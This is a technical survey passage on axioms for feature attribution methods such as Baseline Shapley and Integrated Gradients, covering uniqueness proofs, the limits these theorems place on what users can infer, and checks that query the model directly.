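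## Do the axioms together determine one method?

A uniqueness theorem shows that exactly one method satisfies a given set of axioms. Proving it requires showing that the method satisfies every axiom and that any method satisfying them all gives the same attributions. The result depends on the axioms and on the class of functions they apply to, so different theorems can single out different methods.

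### The proof for the Shapley value

Shapley's theorem uses completeness, symmetry, the dummy axiom and linearity, all stated for the value function $v$. The proof starts from one value function $u_T$ for each non-empty set of features $T$, where $u_T(S) = 1$ if $S$ contains all of $T$, and $u_T(S) = 0$ otherwise.

1. In $u_T$, a feature outside $T$ never adds anything, so the dummy axiom gives it zero. The features in $T$ play equal roles, so symmetry gives them equal attributions. These must sum to 1, so each is $1/|T|$.
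2. Every value function is a constant plus a weighted sum of these simple ones. The weight $c_T$ on $u_T$ is the term for $T$ in the decomposition of the model described earlier.
3. Linearity adds up the results, so $\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} c_T/|T|$. The axioms leave no other possibility.
4. The Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, so it must be equal to this sum.

For example, if the model is $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the input is $(1, 1)$ and the baseline is zero, then $v$ is 1 for every non-empty set, so $v = u_{\{1\}} + u_{\{2\}} - u_{\{1,2\}}$. The attributions are $(1, 0) + (0, 1) - (1/2, 1/2) = (1/2, 1/2)$. This answer comes from the attributions for three other functions, so the proof works only if the method satisfies the axioms on those functions too.

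Lundberg and Lee claimed that symmetry was unnecessary in a related theorem by Young, which uses strong monotonicity instead of linearity. Sundararajan and Najmi disprove this with a method that adds the features in a fixed order and credits each one with the resulting change in the model's output. This method satisfies all of Lundberg and Lee's axioms, but it can differ from the Shapley value. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$ with baseline zero, the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$ gives $(0, 0, 1)$, while the Shapley value gives each feature $1/3$.

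They also point out that the theorem doesn't cover Deep SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for networks, which applies the Shapley value one layer at a time. If a network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then multiplies the result by $x_3$, Deep SHAP gives $(1/4, 1/4, 1/2)$.

### One unique method for each value function

The theorem determines how to divide $v$, but not how to obtain $v$ from a model. As an example, the table uses the model $3x_1 + x_1x_2$ and two equally common records, $(0, 0, 0)$ and $(2, 4, 5)$. It gives the Shapley values at $(2, 4, 5)$ for five value functions.

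| Value function | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zero | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Marginal, absent features drawn together from one record | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Marginal, each absent feature drawn separately | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Conditional | 7/3 | 7/3 | 7/3 | 7 |
| 1 if the known features guarantee the output, 0 otherwise | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Each row gives the only division of its own value function that satisfies Shapley's axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that such differences make the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a reason to prefer one of these methods. The theorem still narrows the dispute, because people who accept the four axioms for $v$ can disagree only about the choice of $v$.

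The theorem does not distinguish Baseline Shapley from conditional Shapley, because Baseline Shapley is a special case of conditional Shapley. To show this, Sundararajan and Najmi construct a distribution in which each feature independently takes its explicand value with a tiny probability and its baseline value otherwise. The features are independent, so knowing some reveals nothing about the rest, which are almost certainly at their baseline values. As that probability approaches zero, the conditional Shapley values approach the Baseline Shapley values.

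### A theorem about models for Baseline Shapley

To avoid this problem, Sundararajan and Najmi state the axioms for the model $f$. They claim that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies linearity, the dummy axiom, symmetry, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity for every attribution problem, subject to minor technical conditions. They don't list completeness, presumably because they treat it as part of the definition of the attribution problem. The theorem is false without it, because a method that gives zero to every feature satisfies the other five axioms.

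Their proof turns each attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems, for which the economists Friedman and Moulin had proved a similar theorem in 1999. In a cost-sharing problem, the baseline is zero, no feature is negative, and the function never decreases when a feature increases.

1. Affine scale invariance lets us shift each feature until its baseline is zero, and reverse its sign if the explicand's value is negative.
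2. Adding a steep enough linear function makes the model non-decreasing. For $x_1x_2 - 2x_1$ at $(1, 1)$, adding $2x_1 + 2x_2$ gives $x_1x_2 + 2x_2$.
3. By linearity, the attributions for the original model are those for the new function minus those for the linear one. In the example, Baseline Shapley gives $(0.5, 2.5) - (2, 2) = (-1.5, 0.5)$.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn found a gap in this argument in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. Theorems about cost sharing assume that nobody's share is negative. A method can satisfy linearity and affine scale invariance but still give negative attributions for a non-decreasing function, and the borrowed theorem doesn't apply to such a method.

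Demand monotonicity closes much of the gap for Baseline Shapley. Suppose feature $i$ is at its baseline value of zero and the model contains a term $x_i^k h$, where $k \geq 1$ and $h$ depends on the other features. Multiplying the feature by $c$ leaves its value at zero but divides the term by $c^k$. Affine scale invariance requires the term's attribution to $x_i$ to stay the same, while linearity requires it to be divided by $c^k$ too, so it must be zero. In any polynomial, a feature at its baseline therefore gets zero attribution. If the polynomial never decreases as $x_i$ rises, demand monotonicity then keeps the attribution to $x_i$ from becoming negative. For other models, it is safer to add the missing condition as an axiom.

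### What was missing from the claim for Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues made a two-part argument for Integrated Gradients in 2017. They claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance, and that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. A path method may take any route $\gamma$ from the baseline to the explicand:

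$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

Adding features one at a time also traces a path, along the edges of the box between the baseline and the explicand. Baseline Shapley averages the attributions over all such paths, so the term "path methods" must include averages to cover it.

The first claim relied on another cost-sharing theorem, which also assumed non-decreasing functions and non-negative shares. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the claim is false without those assumptions, because a path can double back. For example, for $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with baseline zero, a path can go right, up, left and down around the unit square, then straight to the explicand. The loop contributes $(-1, 1)$ and the straight line contributes $(1/2, 1/2)$, for a total of $(-1/2, 3/2)$. This method satisfies all the axioms in the claim but gives $x_1$ a negative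 attribution, even though raising $x_1$ never lowers the output.

Lundstrom and colleagues rule out such results with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions when the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their explicand values. They prove that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an average over monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. The weights in the average can depend on the explicand and baseline but not on the model. The result covers models with continuous derivatives, and an extension covers most ReLU networks.

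The second claim is also false, because symmetry allows paths, described earlier, that leave the straight line when features have unequal values. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, call their example of such a path artificial and see no reason to use it instead of a straight line.

Integrated Gradients isn't always defined. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$ with baseline zero, the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on the straight path from the baseline to the input. Uniqueness theorems for the method don't cover such cases.

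Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2025) repairs the second claim by adding affine scale invariance. If every feature differs from its baseline value, a change of units turns the problem into one with a baseline of all zeros and an explicand of all ones. Symmetry then forces the path to be the diagonal, and changing the units back turns the diagonal into the straight line from the original baseline to the original explicand.

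This theorem still assumes that the method uses a single monotone path, which excludes Baseline Shapley. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the assumption by noting that one path takes less computation than an average over many. That is a good practical reason, but it doesn't show that the resulting attributions are better.

### Characterisations that do not assume a path

Their other theorems cover all attribution methods. One shows that only Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Proportionality requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value when the baseline is zero and the model depends only on the sum of the features.

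Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of investors who put different amounts into a fund whose return depends only on the total. Paying them in proportion to their investments seems fair. They admit that the axiom seems less natural for models, whose features usually can't be added together. Affine scale invariance makes the axiom more relevant by extending it to weighted sums.

Suppose two features add 1 and 3 to a classifier's log-odds, raising the probability from a baseline of 0.5 to 0.982. Integrated Gradients satisfies proportionality, so it divides the increase of 0.482 in the same 1 to 3 ratio as the log-odds, giving 0.121 and 0.362. Baseline Shapley gives 0.130 and 0.352, a ratio of about 1 to 2.7.

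A calculation shows why proportionality is so powerful. Take the model $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1, 2)$ with baseline zero, and write it as

$$x_1^2x_2 = \tfrac16\bigl[(x_1+x_2)^3 + (x_2-x_1)^3 - 2x_2^3\bigr].$$

1. The term $(x_1+x_2)^3$ equals 27, which proportionality divides into $(9, 18)$.
2. Affine scale invariance lets us treat $-x_1$ as the feature. The term $(x_2-x_1)^3$ equals 1, which proportionality divides in the ratio $-1:2$, giving $(-1, 2)$.
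3. The term $2x_2^3$ equals 16 and depends only on $x_2$, so its attributions are $(0, 16)$.
4. By linearity, the attributions for the model are $\tfrac16(8, 4) = (4/3, 2/3)$.

Integrated Gradients gives the same result. This argument works for every polynomial, because every polynomial is a sum of powers of weighted sums. Non-decreasing positivity extends the result to other smooth models. Together with linearity and the dummy axiom, it implies that if two models' slopes in feature $i$ never differ by more than $\epsilon$, their attributions to that feature differ by at most $\epsilon|x_i - x'_i|$. We can therefore replace the model with a polynomial that has nearly the same slope.

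Another theorem replaces affine scale invariance and proportionality with symmetric monotonicity, which compares slopes across features as well as models. If $f$ never rises faster in feature $i$ than $g$ does in feature $j$, then $f$'s attribution per unit of $i$ must be no larger than $g$'s attribution per unit of $j$.

For example, the slope of $x_1x_2^2$ in $x_1$ is $x_2^2$, which is also the slope of $x_2^3/3$ in $x_2$. At $(1, 1)$ with baseline zero, $x_2$ gets the whole output of the second model, which is $1/3$. So $x_1$ must get $1/3$ in the first model, and completeness leaves $2/3$ for $x_2$. Someone who prefers Baseline Shapley's equal split would object that the axiom already assumes attributions should depend on slopes.

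The last theorem specifies the attributions for monomials, which are products of powers of the features' distances from the baseline. Each feature must get credit in proportion to its exponent. Linearity extends this rule to polynomials, and a continuity condition extends it to any function that is the limit of its Taylor polynomials.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example $(x_1 - x'_1)^{100}(x_2 - x'_2)$, with both features 2 above their baselines. The exponent rule gives $x_1$ $100/101$ of the total attribution. They consider this more equitable than Baseline Shapley's equal split, which they call naive. But the exponent may reflect only how someone encoded the data, as in the earlier example where a developer supplied $x_1^2$ as the feature.

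### What separates the two methods

The table compares Sundararajan and Najmi's theorem for Baseline Shapley with Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's proportionality theorem for Integrated Gradients. "Assumed" means that the theorem uses the axiom, and "holds" means that the method satisfies the axiom although the theorem doesn't use it.

| Axiom | Baseline Shapley | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Assumed | Assumed |
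| Linearity | Assumed | Assumed |
| Affine scale invariance | Assumed | Assumed |
| Dummy | Assumed | Holds |
| Symmetry | Assumed | Holds |
| Non-decreasing positivity | Holds | Assumed |
| Demand monotonicity | Assumed | Fails |
| Proportionality | Fails | Assumed |

The methods differ only on the last two axioms. Integrated Gradients breaks demand monotonicity in the earlier example of the clerk who learned to type faster. Baseline Shapley breaks proportionality in the earlier example of $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, where only Integrated Gradients divided the output in proportion to the feature values. No method can satisfy all eight axioms, because only Integrated Gradients satisfies the five in the proportionality theorem, and it breaks demand monotonicity.

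The six axioms that both methods satisfy leave infinitely many options. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a way to move gradually from one method to the other. Divide each feature's change from baseline to explicand into $m$ equal steps, treat every step as a separate player, and add up each feature's Shapley values. With one step this is Baseline Shapley, and as $m$ grows the results approach Integrated Gradients. For $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with baseline zero, the attribution to $x_1$ is

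$$\frac{4m-1}{6m},$$

which is $1/2$ for one step, $7/12$ for two and 0.65 for ten, and approaches $2/3$. All of these methods satisfy the six shared axioms.

Someone who compares explanations as one feature changes has a reason to choose demand monotonicity, while someone explaining a curve applied to a weighted sum has a reason to choose proportionality. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method and suggest that the less common axioms indicate where Integrated Gradients is preferable.

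### How far can a method be from gradient times input?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound how much attributions can differ between methods that satisfy the common axioms, for models whose features lie between 0 and 1. They assume completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, which they call sensitivity. They also assume that if two models' outputs never differ by more than $\delta$, the difference between their attribution vectors for the same explicand has length at most $L\delta$. This is Lipschitz continuity in the model, whereas the stability axioms discussed earlier concern changes to the input.

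For any point $x_0$ in the input space, they prove that

$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + r, \qquad \|r\| \leq \frac{L\,d\,M}{2},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, $d$ is the number of features and $M$ is the model's greatest curvature.

1. Split the model into its linear approximation at $x_0$ and a remainder.
2. The linear part is additive, so completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom fix its attributions, which are the gradient times the distance from the baseline.
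3. The remainder at a point $z$ is at most $\tfrac12 M\|z - x_0\|^2$. No squared distance between two points exceeds $d$, so the remainder is never larger than $dM/2$.
4. The Lipschitz condition turns this into a bound on the remainder's attributions.

With a baseline of zero and $x_0 = x$, the gradient term equals gradient times input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that methods satisfying these axioms can produce similar attributions, and suggest that the methods may share the known problems of gradient times input, such as behaving like an edge detector.

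The bound is too loose to support this for most models. With $L = 1$, $M = 0.1$ and $d = 100$, it equals 5, but if the model outputs a probability, the attributions can't sum to more than 1.

In fact, $L$ can't be as small as 1. If a model depends on one feature and outputs 1 at the explicand and −1 at the baseline, that feature must get an attribution of 2, even though the model's outputs never differ from those of the zero model by more than 1. So $L$ is at least 2, and the bound in the example is at least 10. The bound is informative only when $dM$ is small, which with 100 features requires an almost linear model.

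Integrated Gradients doesn't meet the Lipschitz condition, because a model's output can have a steep slope even when it varies very little. The model $0.01\sin(1000(x_1 - x_2))$ stays within 0.01 of zero, but at $(1, 1)$ with baseline zero its Integrated Gradients attributions are $(10, -10)$. Baseline Shapley gives about $(0.008, -0.008)$. The theorem therefore applies to Baseline Shapley but not to Integrated Gradients.

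We can derive a better bound for Integrated Gradients directly. The gradient at a point on the path differs from the gradient at the explicand by at most $M$ times the distance between the two points. Averaging over the path, we find that the attributions differ from $\nabla f(x) \odot (x - x')$ by at most $M\sqrt{d}/2$, or 0.5 in the example.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose applying the theorem to smoothed versions of ReLU networks, because the kinks in the original networks have no finite curvature. But a smooth function that closely follows a kink has to bend sharply there, so $M$ and the bound grow without limit as the smoothed version approaches the original network.

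### Starting from simple functions

As an alternative to completeness and the dummy axiom, Taimeskhanov and Garreau build attributions from indicator functions, which equal 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. Suppose there are two features, and the rectangle spans $x_1$ from $a$ to $b$ and $x_2$ from $c$ to $e$. In their introductory version, $x_1$ gets an attribution of $e - c$ if its value is between $a$ and $b$, and zero otherwise. Likewise, $x_2$ gets $b - a$ if its value is between $c$ and $e$, and zero otherwise.

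If a rectangle covers $x_1$ from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ from 0 to 0.1, an explicand inside it has attributions $(0.1, 1)$. This is reasonable because every value of $x_1$ falls within the rectangle's range, so only $x_2$ could have put the explicand outside.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau introduce the length $e - c$ so that attributions can differ in size, but linearity requires something like it anyway. If $x_1$ always got an attribution of 1 inside its range, we could cut the rectangle in two across $x_2$, and each half would give $x_1$ an attribution of 1. The total would be 2, although the function hadn't changed.

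To explain a continuous model, they approximate it with a fine grid of rectangles, multiply each rectangle's attributions by the model's value there, and add up the results. Linearity justifies the addition. Continuity in the model, which requires the attributions to converge whenever the approximations converge uniformly, justifies taking the limit. The result is an integral,

$$\phi_j(x, f) = \int f(y)\,d\mu_{j,x}(y),$$

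where the measure $\mu_{j,x}$ specifies how much weight each region of the input space has for feature $j$ at the explicand $x$.

The Riesz–Markov theorem from analysis gives the converse, that every linear and continuous method for continuous models has this form. Baseline Shapley is one such method. With two features, its measure for $x_1$ puts weight $1/2$ on each of $(x_1, x'_2)$ and $(x_1, x_2)$, and weight $-1/2$ on each of $(x'_1, x'_2)$ and $(x'_1, x_2)$. Integrated Gradients is not, because the ripple example shows that it also violates continuity.

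This approach moves the arbitrary choice from the axioms to the measures. Taimeskhanov and Garreau acknowledge that attribution in their framework amounts to choosing a family of measures, and linearity and continuity barely restrict that choice. The introductory version, for instance, gives both features an attribution of 1 for a model that always outputs 1. A different measure would avoid this, but the reason to prefer it would have to come from outside the framework, perhaps from the dummy axiom.

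They suggest choosing measures that do well on an evaluation metric, and show how to do this for recall, the share of truly important features whose attributions exceed a threshold. This requires knowing which features are important, which they acknowledge is often impossible. Recall also doesn't penalise giving credit to unused features. For the model $f = x_1$, putting all the weight for both features on the point $(1, 1)$ gives attributions of $(1, 1)$ and perfect recall, although the model ignores $x_2$.

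## What can a user conclude from a method that satisfies the axioms?

Even if researchers agreed on a set of axioms that only one method satisfies, users would still need to know what they can infer from its numbers. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that calculated Shapley values for the trials' eligibility rules. The study concluded that rules with values close to zero had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment. The dummy axiom doesn't support this conclusion, because it requires features the model doesn't use to get zero, but features the model does use can get zero too.

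If an axiom has the form "if P, then Q", a user who sees that Q is false can conclude that P is false, but if Q is true, P may be true or false. A non-zero attribution from Integrated Gradients or Baseline Shapley therefore proves that the model uses the feature, provided the program computed it exactly. If a person's income rises, nothing else changes, and Baseline Shapley gives income a lower attribution than before, demand monotonicity implies that the model's output falls somewhere as income rises.

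These conclusions are about the function as a whole. People more often want to know how the model behaves near the explicand, for instance whether a slightly higher income would improve their score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of models, attributions from a complete and linear method cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than guessing.

### One attribution, three behaviours

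Suppose a credit model depends only on income, measured in units of \$10,000. The explicand is an income of 5 and the baseline is 0. The table gives the outputs of four possible models, each of which is linear between the incomes shown.

| Model | Output at 0 | At 4 | At 5 | At 6 | Attribution at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
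| D | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −3 |

Under completeness and the dummy axiom, income's attribution is the whole difference between the model's outputs at 5 and 0. This attribution is 2 for models A, B and C, but a small increase in income would raise A's output, leave B's unchanged and lower C's. Models A and D behave identically between 4 and 6, yet their attributions have opposite signs.

We can combine any behaviour near the explicand with any attribution $\phi$ by drawing that behaviour between 4 and 6, setting the output at 0 to $f(5) - \phi$, and joining the two parts with a straight line. If the method compares the explicand with a distribution of baselines, we adjust the slope outside the neighbourhood until the average output is $f(5) - \phi$.

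None of these models has an interaction, so Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley agree on all of them, and a better rule for dividing interactions would not help the user.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with income near the explicand, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees the attribution and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability $h(\phi)$. Two numbers measure how well this works in the worst case:

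$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \text{ rising}} \bigl(1 - h(\phi(f))\bigr), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \text{ falling}} h(\phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the minimum probability of accepting the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the minimum probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true.

The theorem makes two assumptions.

- The feature can vary continuously around the explicand, and at least part of the baseline distribution lies outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.
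- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in either of the two ways near the explicand and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

The method must be complete and must give each feature of an additive model the attribution it would get if the model consisted only of that feature's term. Bilodeau and colleagues call the second condition linearity, though deriving it from linearity as defined earlier also requires the dummy axiom.

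1. By the construction above, some rising model and some falling model have the same attribution.
2. The user sees the same number in both cases, so they reject the null hypothesis with the same probability, $p$.
3. They are right about the rising model with probability $1 - p$ and about the falling model with probability $p$.
4. Specificity is therefore at most $1 - p$ and sensitivity at most $p$, so they add up to at most 1.

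Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 1/2 for each, which also adds up to 1. Fokkema and colleagues earlier showed that continuous attributions must fail to provide recourse at some inputs, whereas the result here applies at every explicand that meets the assumptions.

The theorem is about what users can infer from methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as proving that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, which aren't complete. It doesn't cover conditional Shapley either, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect that a different proof would give a similar result.

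The theorem also applies only to a single explanation. Knowing the prediction too wouldn't help in the example, since models A, B and C all output 2 at the explicand. Attributions for incomes of 4 and 6 would help, because they are 1 and 3 for model A but 3 and 1 for model C.

### Does it matter on average?

A rule for reading attributions could work for 99% of models and still have worst-case specificity and sensitivity no better than a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study an average case, with one feature and models of the form $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that if the average of $x^n$ in the baseline data is between 0.5 and 1, the attribution and the slope at $x = 1$ have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of models.

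When $n = 2$, $x$ averages 0 and $x^2$ averages 0.75, the slope and the attribution have different signs for 31% of models. For example, $x^2 - x$ has a slope of 1 and an attribution of −0.75. The proof requires $x$ to average zero, but this condition is not in the statement of the result. If $x$ averages 0.7 and $x^2$ averages 0.5, the signs differ for only about 3% of models. Most baseline values are then close to 0.7, so the attribution describes a region nearer the explicand.

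Bilodeau and colleagues tested two tasks on real networks. In the recourse task, the user decides whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. In the spurious-feature task, the user decides whether the output responds at all to a feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 test examples per network. To find the right answers, they set one feature to 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. For recourse, they compared the average output for feature values above and below the original. For spurious features, they checked whether the output varied more than it did in 80% of comparable cases. They then tried 40 thresholds for turning attributions into decisions and plotted the rates of true and false positives.

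SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline that set every feature to zero than with one that set every feature to its minimum. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

The tabular results are stronger evidence against complete methods than the image results, because local methods sometimes solved the tabular tasks. In the image tasks, each feature was a single pixel, and changing one pixel slightly may have had too little effect for any method to detect.

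### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model at the inputs the question concerns. In the income example, two evaluations, at 4 and 6, are enough to distinguish models A, B and C, which the attribution cannot do.

More complicated models need more evaluations. Suppose a feature can rise by up to $\delta$, and we want to know whether the output ever changes by at least $\epsilon$ or never changes. If the output is Lipschitz with constant $L$, a change of $\epsilon$ at one value implies some change at every value less than $\epsilon/L$ away. We evaluate the model at $n$ random values and conclude that it uses the feature if any output differs from the original. This test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real change with probability at least

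$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

The formula in the paper has $2\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon$, which overlooks changes that are largest at the end of the interval. The difference matters when there are many features. For a watermark of ten pixels, with $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 random evaluations detect over 90% of changes. But if the change is confined to one corner of the possible inputs, a random evaluation detects it with probability $(1/5)^{10}$, and a 90% chance of detecting it requires about 22 million evaluations.

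A regular grid needs far fewer evaluations. Trying three evenly spaced values for each pixel takes $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ evaluations and detects every such change. That count still grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct querying also requires access to the model, which a developer or auditor may have but a loan applicant usually doesn't.

### Attributions as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give another reason why an attribution can be right for one question and wrong for another. They show that eight methods, including Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP, LIME and the gradient, all approximate the model with a linear one. Each method chooses the linear model $g$ that minimises an average error,

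$$g^* = \arg\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\, \ell(f, g, x, \xi),$$

where $\xi$ is a random change to the explicand $x$ and $\ell$ measures the error. The methods differ in the changes they consider and in how they measure the error. SmoothGrad adds random noise and compares slopes. Integrated Gradients also compares slopes, but at points along the line from the baseline. KernelSHAP switches sets of features to their baseline values and compares outputs.

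For example, the model $x^2$ has a gradient of 4 at $x = 2$. With a baseline of zero, the Integrated Gradients attribution is also 4, but it is the average slope of 2 multiplied by the distance of 2 from the baseline.

| Change in $x$ | Actual change in output | Predicted with gradient | Predicted with average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 2.1 | 0.41 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| From 2 to 0 | −4 | −8 | −4 |

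Han and colleagues prove that no explanation is best in every neighbourhood. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. Every explanation has an error of at least $d$ in some neighbourhood, however accurate it is in another. This follows almost directly from the definition of $d$, and $d$ is zero if the model being explained is linear. Bilodeau and colleagues' result is more damaging for complete methods, because it shows that these methods can fail in the explicand's own neighbourhood.

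Which method does best in a test also depends on the choice of neighbourhood. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest. If an explanation is good, altering these features should hardly change the output. KernelSHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when they set the features to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise instead.

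Han and colleagues suggest choosing between methods by requiring that a method recover the model whenever the model is linear. For continuous features, the gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights, so they pass. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. This is a weak reason to reject them, since a user who knows a feature's value can divide by it to recover the weight, unless the value is zero.

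The sine wave example is a better argument against switching continuous features on and off. The model $\sin(\pi x)$ outputs 0 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so KernelSHAP gives the feature an attribution of zero at $x = 1$, although the slope there is $-\pi$.

Kumar and colleagues had earlier argued that Shapley values don't suit the purposes people want explanations for. Their example of a person whose score is already at its maximum illustrates this, but the attribution there is wrong only if it is used to answer whether the person should change the feature.

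### When does an explanation narrow down the model?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation adds to what a user already knows. The user knows that the model belongs to some class of functions, and knows its prediction for the explicand. Let $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ be the functions in the class that give this prediction, and $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ those that also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ is less complex than $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$. Their measure is Rademacher complexity, which is how well the functions in a class can fit random labels:

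$$R_n(\mathcal F) = \mathbb{E}\, \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i f(x_i),$$

where the $x_i$ are random inputs and each label $\sigma_i$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability.

Under this definition, an explanation that merely repeats the prediction is uninformative. The results for the gradient and for marginal Shapley depend on what the user knows in advance.

| What the user knows about the model | Explanation | Informative? |
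|---|---|---|
| It is linear, with bounded weights | Gradient | Yes |
| It is within a small distance of a linear function | Gradient | No |
| It has bounded slope and curvature | Gradient | Yes |
| It is a decision tree of limited depth | Marginal Shapley | Yes, for large enough $n$ |
| It is a decision tree of any depth | Marginal Shapley | No |
| It is a sum of one-feature trees of any depth | Marginal Shapley | No |

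The proof for deep trees uses the fact that the Shapley values depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with the explicand. A deep enough tree can fit any other finite set of points using tiny regions that avoid those inputs. The result in the last row holds even though marginal Shapley recovers each feature's contribution to an additive model exactly, because it recovers the contribution only at the explicand's own value, and an unrestricted tree can produce any output at other values.

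The results for the gradient also correct a claim by Bilodeau and colleagues that the gradient always detects whether the output responds to a feature in a small enough neighbourhood. In their proof, they choose the neighbourhood after the model. If the neighbourhood is fixed first, a model could be flat at the explicand and rise steeply just beyond it, still within the neighbourhood. Its gradient at the explicand would be zero, as it would be if the model ignored the feature. A bound on the model's curvature rules out this case.

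Shapley values can easily be informative in this sense. The proof for shallow trees uses only completeness, which lets a user calculate the model's average output from the attributions and the prediction. Reporting the average output alone would be informative by the same argument, so the result doesn't support the way Shapley values divide credit. An uninformative explanation can also answer a narrow question perfectly, as the gradient does when a user wants to know the slope at one point.

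Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose more than the explanation, such as a certificate that the gradient changes slowly within a stated distance of the input being explained. They prove that this certificate makes gradient explanations informative even to a user who otherwise knows only that the model's slope is bounded. They find it hard to imagine that current methods could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act without such additions.

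### What the axioms are good for

These results limit what users can infer, but the axioms are still useful. In the income example, the attribution of 2 is correct as a comparison with the baseline. A method that gave income zero there, or credited a feature the model ignores, would be wrong for all three models, and the axioms rule out such errors for every model.

Axioms also help explain why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices: the value function, the reference input, the path between reference and explicand, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. They argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. A reader could use such a report to see, for instance, that two analysts used different baselines, but it wouldn't help anyone distinguish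 models A, B and C, whose attributions rest on identical choices.

A user who knows more about the model can conclude more. If the user knows that the credit model is linear, an attribution of 2 for an income 5 units above the baseline means that each extra unit of income adds 0.4 to the output. A weaker guarantee also helps. Suppose the bank certifies that its model's output moves in only one direction as income rises, whatever the other features are, but doesn't reveal which direction. The changes that Baseline Shapley averages then all have the same sign, so a positive attribution for an income above the baseline shows that raising income never lowers the output. This rules out model C but not model B.

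### Axioms for a stated question

Another approach is to choose the question first and then write axioms for it. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, ask which features are enough to guarantee a classifier's decision. In their example, a bank approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than \$50,000 in the bank. If an applicant meets all these conditions, the approval has three abductive explanations, which are the minimal sets of features that guarantee it: age with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone.

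Showing the applicant one set would hide the others, and in larger models there may be too many to list. Biradar and colleagues therefore turn the sets into one score per feature, in three ways:

- the Holler–Packel index counts the sets that contain the feature;
- the Deegan–Packel index also counts them, but gives a set of $k$ features a weight of $1/k$;
- the Responsibility index is $1/k$ for the smallest set that contains the feature.

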